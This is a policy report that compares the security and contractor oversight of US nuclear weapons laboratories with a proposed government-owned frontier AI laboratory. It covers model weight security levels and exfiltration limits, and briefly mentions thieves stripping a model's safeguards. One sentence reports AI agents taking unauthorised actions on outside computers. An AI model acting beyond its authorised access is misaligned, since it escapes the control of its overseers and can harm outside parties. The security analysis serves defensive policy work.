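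General Groves's main safeguard was to tell each person only what their job required. Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow regular meetings at which the scientists discussed the whole project. Stricter separation might have limited the losses, but Fuchs and Hall both worked on the plutonium bomb and would have known a great deal about it anyway. The openness was also useful in the summer of 1944, when the laboratory found that its first design for a plutonium bomb would not work and had to reorganise quickly around a different one.

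Neither the laboratory nor the Army caught the spies. American codebreakers reading wartime Soviet cables identified Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950, more than three years after he had left Los Alamos. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb closely modelled on the American one. Historians usually estimate that the spies saved the Soviets a year or two. Congress had already tightened the rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 by requiring the FBI to investigate contractors' staff before they saw atomic secrets. Such an investigation might have exposed Fuchs's communist past, but it would probably have found little about Hall, who was a teenager.

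### Wen Ho Lee and the Rudman report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a document describing features of several American warheads, including the W-88, which submarines carry. DOE investigators suspected a leak from Los Alamos and focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who wrote computer codes there. The press reported the story in March 1999, and within days the University of California dismissed Lee on the instructions of Energy Secretary Bill Richardson.

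In June 1999, a panel led by former senator Warren Rudman delivered the inquiry President Clinton had requested, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. After interviewing more than 100 people in 90 days, the panel concluded that DOE had the worst record on secrecy its members had ever encountered. Laboratories had periodically declared thousands of classified documents lost, and Los Alamos had kept documents on advanced weapon designs on library shelves open to the public. Background checks for clearances could take years, and the backlog ran to tens of thousands. Some counterintelligence officers did the job part-time.

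The panel was much more cautious about espionage, and it had no authority to judge particular cases. It found that the evidence mostly supported "plausible inferences" about what foreign governments had obtained, but not proof. A few weeks earlier, a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox had claimed that China had stolen design information on all the most advanced American warheads. Rudman's panel preferred the intelligence agencies' more guarded assessment and accused leaders in both Congress and the executive branch of exaggeration.

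The case against Lee then largely collapsed. After his dismissal, investigators found that he had copied classified weapons codes to an unsecured part of the laboratory's network and then to portable tapes, some of which they never recovered. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 offences, none of them espionage, and he spent nine months in custody, mostly in solitary confinement. An FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee's conduct. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, prosecutors dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised for his treatment. A Justice Department review later found that DOE's inquiry had wrongly narrowed the search to Los Alamos and to Lee, although many people elsewhere had access to the same information.

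Lee's copying was still a serious breach. He did most of it in 1993 and 1994, and the laboratory did not notice for about five years. DOE also let him keep his access to secrets for more than a year after the FBI said its investigation no longer required it. After the discovery, Richardson stopped classified computing at the three weapons laboratories for about two weeks while they made it harder to move secret files to unsecured machines.

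DOE also introduced polygraph tests for many employees. The National Academies concluded in 2002 that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal agency staff. Around the same time, two Asian American academic associations urged scientists to boycott the weapons laboratories over Lee's treatment. The response to a supposed spy therefore lost the laboratories some goodwill among the people they needed to recruit. Nobody has shown who gave China the W-88 information, or whether anyone at a laboratory did.

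### The missing drives and the disks that never existed

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff found that two hard drives containing nuclear weapons information were missing from a vault. The drives belonged to a team that would respond to a nuclear accident or a terrorist's bomb. Staff searched for more than three weeks before DOE learned they were missing. In June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, in an area that searchers had already checked. The FBI found no evidence of espionage, and nobody faced charges.

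The vault had no log of who had taken the drives, because the government had dropped many of its inventory rules for secret material in the early 1990s. Rudman complained that DOE had done little to follow his panel's advice, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). The department then required much closer tracking, and Los Alamos eventually began using bar codes for its classified disks.

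In July 2004 an inventory at Los Alamos failed to find two classified computer disks. A laser injured a student's eye a week later, and the director, Pete Nanos, stopped almost all work at the laboratory. Some activities did not restart until 2005. In January 2005 DOE and the FBI concluded that the disks had never existed, although staff had issued bar codes for them and entered the codes in the records.

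The GAO reported in 2005 that nobody would know the full cost of the shutdown, because the laboratory had not tracked it. Los Alamos estimated $121 million and the NNSA $370 million. DOE also cut the university's fee. The record-keeping was poor enough to justify action, and the laboratory afterwards reduced its stock of classified disks and stored them in fewer places. But stopping the work of thousands of people who had nothing to do with the disks cost far more than the record-keeping error.

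Security lapses at Los Alamos continued after its operator changed. In October 2006, four months after the new company took over, local police found classified documents in a home they were searching for drugs. A subcontractor's employee had taken them there. The GAO later counted 57 incidents between October 2002 and June 2007 that compromised, or might have compromised, classified information at the laboratory. DOE placed 37 of them in its most serious category.

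### The break-in at Y-12

Rudman's panel had praised the guards, fences and locks at the weapons sites as among the most advanced in the world, apart from some isolated shortcomings. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building that stores most of the country's highly enriched uranium. Oak Ridge Today (2012) named them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli. Rice was an 82-year-old nun. They painted slogans and beat on the wall with a hammer.

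POGO, a group that campaigns on government waste, says in *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* that a single guard arrived about 20 minutes after the activists did. The activists did not enter the building and posed no risk to the uranium, but a better-equipped group might have used the delay. A jury convicted the activists of sabotage, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2015 because they had not meant to harm national defence.

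The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) traced the failure to both the guards and their managers. Alarms went off, but guards did not treat them as urgent because false alarms were so common. An important camera had been out of service for about six months. Some guards heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. Y-12 had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the safest sites in the country.

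One company operated the plant and maintained its cameras and alarms, while another supplied the guards under a separate contract. When the guard company raised concerns about new equipment, the plant operator decided that many of these concerns could wait. After the break-in, the NNSA put the guards under the plant operator and made the operator explain why it should keep its contract. The operator repaired most of the critical equipment and added barriers.

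### Why the failures recurred

At Y-12, the separate contracts let each company treat part of the problem as the other's responsibility. The Lee case had a similar gap, because DOE, the FBI and the laboratory each had reason to act on his access but waited for another to do so. Rudman's panel thought that DOE had so many layers of management that it was almost impossible to tell who was responsible. An AI laboratory could easily have the same problem if one company owned the model, another owned the data centre and a third employed the guards, so the contract should make a single organisation responsible for the whole system.

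The government also relied on operators to report on themselves. The NNSA's local office used the contractors' own assessments to tell headquarters that security at Y-12 was performing well. The inspector general found that federal officials knew about the growing list of broken equipment but thought they could not intervene as long as the operator had identified the faults and arranged temporary substitutes. The officials attributed this to the NNSA's system of checking a contractor's own controls, an approach that the National Academy of Public Administration warned about a year later.

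Outside tests are less reliable if the operator knows what is coming. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector visiting Y-12 after the break-in saw a copy of the next day's written test in a guard official's patrol vehicle. The inspectors had to rewrite the test.

The guards at Y-12 ignored real alarms because they had heard too many false ones, while the director at Los Alamos treated a clerical error as a loss of secrets. Both sites lacked reliable records of what was normal, such as which sensors worked and which disks existed. Better maintenance of the existing alarms probably would have helped, while adding more would not have. Maintenance also places almost no burden on researchers.

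The conflict between science and secrecy is harder to manage, because scientists make progress by sharing results. The weapons laboratories relied on foreign visitors, and Rudman's panel called some of them all but irreplaceable. But the panel also found cases where a visiting foreign scientist supervised staff who held clearances. It denied that the government had to choose between science and secrecy, and cited NASA and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, as organisations with good science and respectable security. Neither is a close comparison, since DARPA has no laboratories of its own and NASA has fewer secrets. A more practical answer is to keep classified and open work at separate sites, as a University of California committee recommended in 1996.

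### What the NNSA changed

Rudman's panel thought DOE could not reform itself. Nine Energy Secretaries had served in 22 years, and officials had learned to wait for reforming ones to leave. They had even resisted a 1998 presidential order on counterintelligence. The panel proposed either a largely self-governing agency inside DOE or an independent one like NASA. Its members were unanimous that the laboratories should never come under the Defense Department.

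Congress chose the first option and created the NNSA in October 1999. The agency began work on 1 March 2000. Its administrator answers to the Energy Secretary, but other DOE officials cannot give orders to its staff. This was supposed to produce a single chain of command in which officials took security seriously.

The evidence that the NNSA improved security is weak. The drives disappeared two months after it began work, too soon to blame it, but the disks, the documents in the house and the break-in all came later, when it was in charge. The GAO found in 2007 that the NNSA's site offices still had too few staff with security expertise. At Y-12, gaps between the NNSA's policies and DOE's probably contributed to the slow repairs. The congressional panel that declared the reform a failure in 2014 was judging the management of the whole weapons programme, not just security. Without the NNSA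 the record might have been worse, but its first dozen years give no sign that moving responsibility to a new agency was enough. Rudman's panel had predicted this, saying the attitudes of the people who ran the laboratories would matter more than the management structure.

### Five levels of security for AI models

An AI company's most valuable secret is its model weights. Someone who steals them can run the model without any monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that they can also remove the model's safeguards and pass it on. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels for weights. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it.

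| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | All copies of the weights in a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest staff | A programme to detect insider threats, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four layers |
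| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | An isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence, and eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data relies on the size of the weights, which take up terabytes. If the only connection out of a system carried one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, and someone might notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs for hidden data, so that a secret theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them very useful and cheap, while others thought they would do little good and seriously hamper legitimate work.

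RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so. A nonprofit task force has since drafted a standard for reaching it by 2028 or 2029, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of what is public. The weights would stay in sealed parts of a network with no outside connection, and nobody could enter the facilities alone. Large transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

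The levels are only a rough guide. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required, but some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The levels may also become harder to reach. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study and now calls for a national effort to reach SL5, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help weaker attackers.

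### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which would be enough against criminals but not against a state such as China. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two unnamed people and notes that Reuters could not verify it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports Anthropic's reply that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* notes that outsiders cannot determine a company's exact level.

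However, Anthropic's own account is consistent with the anonymous rating. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, the company said in its August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers, and that no leading developer had reached that standard. Anthropic had little reason to understate its security, so its admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating.

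Less valuable systems have also been breached. In April 2026, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, though using a model is much less serious than copying its weights. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI.

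Harris and Harris (2025), who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, go much further in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They claim that the Chinese government has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. They also say company insiders told them states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Their sources are anonymous, parts of the report are redacted, and it does not identify a stolen model. The public cases they cite involve attempts to trick OpenAI staff, trade secrets that a Google engineer took, and a cryptographic key stolen from Microsoft. RAND knew of one or perhaps two leaks of leading models' weights, both from companies that had shared them with outside users.

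The claims could still be true, since Los Alamos did not learn that Fuchs was a spy until years after he left. But the Lee case is a reason not to treat them as established. In that case, officials inferred a theft from a foreign document, and the pressure to find a culprit led them to the wrong conclusion about the one scientist they prosecuted. Harris and Harris warn that China recruits people with family ties there, including American citizens. That may justify careful vetting of everyone with access to weights, but family ties to China are not evidence against any particular researcher.

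### Which nuclear measures would carry over

Clearances would carry over to frontier AI, and a government laboratory could apply them more thoroughly than a company can. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff vetting, which they call the strongest approximation of government clearances that a private company could manage, but they leave open whether it would be good enough. An operator's staff at a federal site could hold actual clearances. The drawbacks are the long wait for an investigation and the loss of most foreign researchers, so it would make sense to require clearances only for people who could copy the model weights or control the systems that protect them. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce that group to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this was impractical and unnecessary. Clearances would not catch everyone, as Hall's case suggests.

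Isolated networks would also work for AI, and they suit a government laboratory with one sponsor better than a company that has to connect its models to the internet to serve customers. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests a small SL5 cluster for an enlarged CAISI. It estimates that setting up the whole centre would cost $155–275 million, which is modest because the cluster would examine models rather than train the largest ones. But if the operator brought in a copy of its commercial model, isolation would protect only that copy. The original would remain on the company's own network, where it would be easier to steal.

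Isolation would slow research more than any other measure. Staff could not freely download software or use outside AI tools, and new data would have to pass screening first. The draft standard says that training one model across several distant sites might become impossible, while large companies increasingly want to use several data centres at once. Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, says such changes could slow model development. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. A testing laboratory could accept the delay, but one trying to keep up with commercial developers might fall behind before it was secure.

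Isolated networks are also designed on the assumption that the threat comes from people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes AI agents taking unauthorised actions on outside computers in 2026, a hazard that nuclear security measures were not built for.

Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping spies, would take the least of researchers' time. Companies can monitor their own systems, but they cannot read foreign cables as the codebreakers did in the 1940s. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence create channels to pass threat information to industry. A contractor-run laboratory with cleared staff could receive this information more easily. The counterintelligence staff should not report only to the laboratory's managers, and should have to justify their suspicions to someone who is not under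 pressure to find a spy.

None of this would fully protect the knowledge in researchers' heads. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out a separate five-level scheme for protecting methods. They consider methods harder to protect than weights because methods are spread across many people and documents. Some of their measures would limit remote work, travel and communication, which would recreate much of the wartime secrecy that Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to relax.

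Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it. In September 2026 the FBI and two other federal agencies warned that six Chinese companies had copied capabilities from American models through distillation, which involves collecting a model's answers on a large scale and training on them (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). A laboratory that kept its models away from the public would be largely safe from this, but a company that sold access to its models would not, however well it guarded the weights.

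## Disciplining an operator with fees and recompetition

After the 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos over two classified disks that had never existed, the NNSA punished the University of California by cutting its fee. The university could have earned $8.7 million that year, with $3.5 million fixed and the rest dependent on performance. NNSA (2005) announced that it would pay $2.9 million and described this as the largest fee reduction in the history of the national laboratories. The university lost $5.8 million, a small fraction of what the shutdown had cost the government.

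Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays for most of the operator's mistakes. A sponsor can give the operator a reason to avoid them by reducing its fee or giving the contract to someone else.

### The sanctions in a contract

The NNSA's *Management and Operating Contract for the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), which replaced the university's contract, shows how these sanctions work. Each year the NNSA drew up a plan of objectives and tried to agree on it with the operator, but the NNSA's site manager had the final say. When the year ended, the operator had five working days to submit a self-assessment, and an NNSA official then decided how much fee it had earned. Thirty percent of the maximum fee was fixed, and the other 70% depended on this decision.

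Good ratings also earned the operator more time. The basic term ran to September 2013, and the operator could add up to 13 years, one at a time. If it missed four of these yearly extensions, it lost the right to earn any more. It could also lose up to four years it had already earned after a serious failure. Losing a year was a heavy penalty because the operator lost that year's entire fee.

A separate clause let the government cut the fee for a serious safety or security failure, no matter how good the operator's ratings were. The government could also order the operator to stop work for 90 days, or terminate the contract for default. Sponsors rarely go that far with a national laboratory. In the best-known case, DOE dismissed Associated Universities as operator of Brookhaven in 1997, after radioactive tritium leaked into the groundwater. The nonprofit kept its other laboratory, the National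 Radio Astronomy Observatory, which Gallo notes it has run since 1956. More often, a sponsor lets the contract run out and invites rival bids, a process called *recompetition*.

### Los Alamos goes to competition

For decades DOE did not regularly hold open competitions for its laboratories. Congress then required competition in its spending laws for fiscal 1998 to 2009, unless the Energy Secretary granted a waiver and justified it in detail. In 2003 DOE announced that it would open the Los Alamos contract to competition when it expired in 2005. The University of California had held the contract since 1943. The NNSA attributed the decision to weak business practices, including staff misuse of laboratory purchasing cards. The American Physical Society reported that some people at Los Alamos thought critics had exaggerated the problems and saw no need for a competition (APS 2006).

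The university bid with the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms. Their rival was a team led by Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas, according to Nextgov's *UC/Bechtel to manage Los Alamos* (2005). The Department of Energy had invited bidders to propose a maximum fee of between $53.4 million and $79.7 million a year, at least six times the $8.7 million the university could earn before. Presumably it thought large companies would not take on the work and the risk to their reputations for the old fee. The university's team won, and the contract set the maximum at $73.3 million for each of the first three full years, or 4% of the expected yearly cost of $1.83 billion. The maximum then fell in steps to $59.5 million in fiscal 2013.

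The new company, Los Alamos National Security, took over on 1 June 2006 after a six-month transition that cost about $11.8 million and earned it no fee. The department had guaranteed every employee except the top managers a job at the same pay, with similar benefits. The government owned the site and equipment, so those stayed too. To prepare for the next handover, the contract required that a later operator be able to take over the data in any business software the company brought in from its parents. It also gave the government a permanent licence for any later operator to use that software at Los Alamos.

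A handover therefore changes the parent companies, the senior managers and some of the administrative systems, while most of the scientists and technicians stay. Charles McMillan, who led both the laboratory and the company that ran it, made a similar point when the company was about to lose the contract. He considered the laboratory bigger than the contract, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*.

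### The waste drum

On 14 February 2014 a drum of plutonium waste from Los Alamos ruptured in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository 2,150 feet under the New Mexico desert. The waste contained nitrate salts, which workers had mixed with an organic cat litter to absorb liquid. The mixture heated up until the drum burst. The release contaminated part of the repository and exposed about 20 workers to low doses of radiation. The repository stayed closed for almost three years, and the recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

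NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) rated the company "Unsatisfactory" for operations but "Very Good" for nuclear weapons and other national security work. Those ratings alone would probably have left it a large part of its fee, but the government declared a "first-degree performance failure", the most serious grade, and paid $6.25 million out of a possible $63.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). The NNSA also refused to extend the contract for that year and took back a year the company had already earned. Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015) reported that the contract would now end on 1 October 2017. The repository's own operator earned 7% of its available fee, or $561,266, according to Exchange Monitor's *WIPP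 Contractor NWP Earns Only 7 Percent of FY’14 Available Fee*.

The NNSA had been much more lenient before the accident. In fiscal 2013 Los Alamos stopped work at several nuclear facilities, including its plutonium plant, to correct safety problems. Exchange Monitor's *Watchdog Groups Call for Major Fee Cut For Lab Contractor* (2014) reports that the company still earned $41.9 million that year. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2014), a campaign group, complained that the NNSA had earlier used a waiver to give the company an extension even though its score was below the required 80%.

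Severe fee cuts are rare across DOE. A GAO review found only three cases in which an operator earned less than half of its incentive fee, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 09*. Two followed the 2014 accidents at the repository, and the third followed a poor security rating at Livermore in 2008. The three cases did not include the operator of Y-12 in 2012, when three activists reached the uranium building.

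### The change to Triad

The company missed its safety targets in every year from fiscal 2012 to 2015. As a result, its contract, which could have lasted until 2026, ended in 2018, according to GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019). The NNSA kept the company on until 31 October 2018, a year longer than it had planned after the drum accident. The agency received four bids to replace it and chose Triad National Security, which consists of Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California.

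The University of California has therefore been part of every operator Los Alamos has had, and Gallo notes that press reports questioned how much Triad could change with the university still involved. The university has not suffered much financially either. It expected $22.5 million in fees from Los Alamos and Livermore in 2019, Exchange Monitor reports, compared with a maximum of $8.7 million for running Los Alamos alone in 2004. The figures are not directly comparable, since the 2019 figure covers two laboratories and reflects 15 years of inflation. But the penalties fell on a company that existed only to run Los Alamos, and the university, one of its owners, could join the next bid.

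The NNSA also abandoned long contracts that let the operator earn extra years. Triad's contract has a five-year base term, worth about $11.3 billion, and five one-year options. DOE had tried the earlier kind of contract at Sandia and, against the GAO's advice, adopted it at other laboratories before evaluating the trial.

The NNSA expected the 2018 competition to save $76.1 million over ten years, mainly because Triad's fee was lower, and to cost $14.8 million. The net saving of about $61 million is roughly 0.3% of what the laboratory would spend in that time. The government could perhaps have negotiated a lower fee without a competition. Officials told the GAO that the main purpose of the competition was to improve safety culture, but the NNSA did not mention safety culture in its report to Congress on the benefits.

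### Y-12, Pantex and Pacific Northwest

Competitions can also fail or drag on. When the activists broke into Y-12 in July 2012, the NNSA was already taking bids to run it together with Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear warheads. In January 2013 the NNSA chose Consolidated Nuclear Security, a company led by Bechtel and Lockheed Martin. The losing bidders protested to the GAO, which also rules on contract disputes, and the GAO partly agreed with them. The new company took over in July 2014, two years after the break-in.

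The next competition went worse. The NNSA chose a replacement in November 2021, but losing bidders protested again, and in May 2022 it cancelled the award and decided to hold a separate competition for each plant. It awarded the Pantex contract, which NNSA (2024) values at $6.456 billion, to PanTeXas Deterrence on 13 June 2024. Consolidated Nuclear Security, which the NNSA had tried to replace, kept running both plants in the meantime.

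DOE has never held a competition like these for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Battelle has run the laboratory under the same contract since 1964, and the laboratory spent $1.6 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2024. Its history shows that a laboratory can do well without changing operators, but not that competitions are useless. DOE generally holds one when it is dissatisfied, sees better alternatives or wants to change the mission, so the contract may have lasted because Battelle did good work. Pacific Northwest also does not make plutonium weapon parts, the work that caused much of the trouble at Los Alamos.

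Battelle has other reasons to perform well. It runs or helps to run several other DOE laboratories, and the NNSA considered bidders' past performance when it awarded the Los Alamos contract in 2018. An operator that wants more contracts has to protect its record even at a laboratory where nobody is bidding against it.

### Whether competition improved the laboratories

A commission told DOE in 2003 that competition "imposes discipline" in a way that oversight alone cannot. But in a 2009 assessment quoted by Gallo, after a decade of competitions, DOE said the new operators had "in most cases not surpassed" the old ones. DOE added that the improvements it had seen might have happened anyway.

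The safety record at Los Alamos supports DOE's assessment. The company that won the contract in 2005 had a worse accident than any that had led to the competition. In fiscal 2004 the university's rating was "good" for its scientific mission and unsatisfactory for operations, and ten years later the new company's ratings were much the same. This suggests much of the problem came from things the competition did not change, such as old buildings, dangerous materials, the workforce and the government's own oversight.

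Triad may have done a little better. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture ‘Needs Improvement,’ According To NNSA* describes the laboratory as slightly safer than before, but according to a 2022 GAO report, NNSA officials thought it too early to judge Triad's overall success on the new contract's goals. The first competition brought no obvious improvement in security either, since lapses continued after 2006. No independent study has compared the quality of the science before and after either change of operator.

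The larger fee may also have led managers to focus more on their ratings, as the National Research Council warned in 2012. The ratings provide some evidence of this. In fiscal 2014 Los Alamos met all 127 of its main weapons milestones, but only after the NNSA agreed to change one because the plutonium plant was closed. Changing an impossible target is reasonable, but it means a perfect score partly reflects how well the operator negotiated.

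The fee was too small to have reshaped the laboratories' budgets. The council's study (National Academies edition) cites a fee increase of about $35 million in fiscal 2011 and describes it as unlikely to have been the main cause of the laboratories' financial difficulties. But the fee was the only profit the government paid on top of reimbursing costs, so the parent companies of Los Alamos National Security had a strong reason to care about the ratings. The claim that they managed the ratings at the expense of the work is plausible, but nobody has measured whether they did.

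### The same fees at an AI laboratory

Suppose a government-owned AI laboratory spent $10 billion a year and paid its operator at the rates that Los Alamos has paid. The last column compares the fee with annual company revenue of $50 billion, a round figure that is probably low for OpenAI or Anthropic in late 2026.

| Los Alamos fee | Share of laboratory spending | Fee on $10 billion | Share of $50 billion revenue |
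|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, fiscal 2004 (after the penalty) | 0.16% | $16 million | 0.03% |
| Los Alamos National Security, fiscal 2008 | 3.5% | $347 million | 0.7% |
| Los Alamos National Security, fiscal 2013 | 1.9% | $189 million | 0.4% |
| Los Alamos National Security, fiscal 2014 (after the penalty) | 0.28% | $28 million | 0.06% |

The percentages are approximate. The 2004 and 2008 percentages use the $1.83 billion yearly cost in the 2005 contract. Those for 2013 and 2014 use a yearly average of about $2.2 billion, calculated from the $27.6 billion that DOE Office of Inspector General (2021) reports for the whole contract over a little more than 12 years. The 2008 payment combines a fixed fee of $22.0 million with $41.5 million of a possible $51.3 million in incentives, according to NNSA (2008).

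At the 2008 rate, the fee would equal about two and a half days of the company's revenue. A penalty as severe as the one in 2014 would cost it about $320 million, or less than 1% of its annual revenue. The comparison slightly understates the fee's importance, because almost all of the fee is profit, unlike most of the company's revenue. But the operator would also have to cover any pay above the reimbursement limit. If it paid 500 researchers what Anthropic spends per employee on average, including equity, the excess would be about $300 million a year, which is most of the fee.

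A larger fee would not solve the problem. Federal law limits the fixed fee on a cost-reimbursed research contract to 15% of the estimated cost. Even a 15% fee would be $1.5 billion, or 3% of the company's revenue, and it would give the operator more reason to manage its ratings. An AI company would probably care more about its reputation, its access to a large government cluster and its other federal business than about the fee. A sponsor could penalize the operator through any of these, although the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows how easily a threat to a company's unrelated business can become retaliation.

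### Why replacement could be an empty threat

The sponsor of an AI laboratory would therefore have to rely mainly on the threat of replacement. At Los Alamos this threat was credible because the people who knew how to design and maintain the weapons would stay if the contractor changed. If an AI company ran a laboratory with its own researchers, code and base model, all of these could leave with it. The sponsor would have an expensive cluster and nobody who could train the next model on it, so the company could ignore a bad rating.

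The sponsor might also find few other bidders. The GAO review found that about half of DOE's spending on operating contracts in fiscal 2015 went to contracts that DOE had awarded without competition or after receiving only one offer. A frontier AI laboratory could attract even fewer bidders, because far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than can run a nuclear site.

Competitions are also slow for a field that moves as fast as AI. DOE estimated in 2009 that each one took about 18 months of its staff's time and cost a bidder $3 million to $5 million. At Los Alamos, three years passed between the decision to compete the contract and the 2006 handover. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time, and an operator that expected to lose would have little reason to put its best people on the work.

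Contract terms could make the threat of recompetition more credible, but the sponsor would have to obtain them before the first training run, while it could still choose among operators.

The government should regularly receive copies of the laboratory's model weights, so that it does not depend on a departing operator's goodwill. Its licence for the base model and training code should also cover later operators. The software clause in the 2005 Los Alamos contract is a useful starting point, because it gave later operators permanent rights that applied only at that laboratory. An AI company would object more strongly than Bechtel did, since the next operator might be a direct competitor. The contract could require the licensed material to stay on the laboratory's isolated systems and forbid the new operator to use it elsewhere.

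An operator has little reason to document its work well enough for a replacement to take over. The sponsor could make part of each year's fee depend on whether a separate team can train a small model from the operator's records. This test would be harder to manipulate than a self-assessment, and it would give the sponsor a few people who know how the training works.

The laboratory's researchers should work for a company that exists only to run the laboratory, as they do at Los Alamos, and the next operator should have to offer them jobs on similar terms. The contract could limit how many key researchers the parent company lends to the laboratory, because they would return to the parent when the contract ends. Researchers could still resign, and some would follow the parent company, but the others would not need to move.

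During a handover, the outgoing operator could stay on alongside its replacement for six months or more, and the sponsor could hold back part of the outgoing operator's fee until the new team had completed its own training run. The Los Alamos contract already delayed most of the incentive fee until the yearly rating was complete.

A sponsor could also pay a second, smaller team at another site, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it opened Livermore. This would cost more, but the sponsor would always have another team with recent experience of training models.

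These terms would work best if the laboratory trained its own models from the beginning. If it depended on regular deliveries of the parent company's newest commercial model, the licence would cover only the versions already delivered. A new operator could keep those running, but the laboratory would start to fall behind as soon as the old operator left.

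## Whether AI companies could operate government-owned laboratories

A sponsor that wanted a laboratory to train frontier models would struggle to find an experienced operator outside the AI companies. Large companies have taken on comparable work. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. The telephone company AT&T operated it without profit from 1949 to 1993. Honeywell, an industrial manufacturer, now operates it for a fee through a wholly owned subsidiary.

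### Why AT&T took Sandia

Sandia began in 1945 as the division of Los Alamos that assembled bombs. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), a history that Sandia published, reports that the University of California's Regents did not think an academic institution should do such work in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Commission asked Mervin Kelly, a senior executive at AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories, to study the problem, and he agreed that Sandia needed industrial management. The commission then offered the job to AT&T, which owned both Bell Laboratories and a large manufacturer, Western Electric. Today's conflict-of-interest rules would make it hard for a company to get such a contract after one of its executives had given that advice.

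At the commission's request, President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, on 13 May 1949 that the company had an opportunity "to render an exceptional service in the national interest". Four months earlier the Justice Department had brought an antitrust suit to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T, which would have split up the combination the commission wanted to hire. Wilson asked for assurance that the contract would not count against AT&T in court, a record that the government had approached AT&T first, and a statement explaining the work to shareholders. He also refused a fee because, like DuPont at Hanford, AT&T did not want to be accused of profiting from weapons.

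Some people have suspected that AT&T took the job to escape the lawsuit. Furman doubts this, but the evidence is mixed. After talking to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, Wilson recorded his impression that the company could carry on without further attack, though Lilienthal never said so outright. The government refused AT&T's request to postpone the case, but the case made no progress until 1951. In 1956 AT&T accepted stricter regulation and kept Western Electric. An AI company facing an antitrust case might also hope that running a federal laboratory would protect it, and its rivals would suspect it of doing so for that reason.

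General James McCormack, who negotiated for the commission, wanted to pay a fee so that he could make AT&T "pay for blunders". Western Electric's negotiator refused the fee and in return wanted the contract to require only "good industrial practice", without a detailed list of allowable costs. The government agreed to reimburse all costs except those resulting from wilful misconduct or bad faith by the senior officers, and to cover harm to outsiders even when the operator had been negligent. Western Electric put $1,000 into a new subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, which bought savings bonds with the money and owned almost nothing else.

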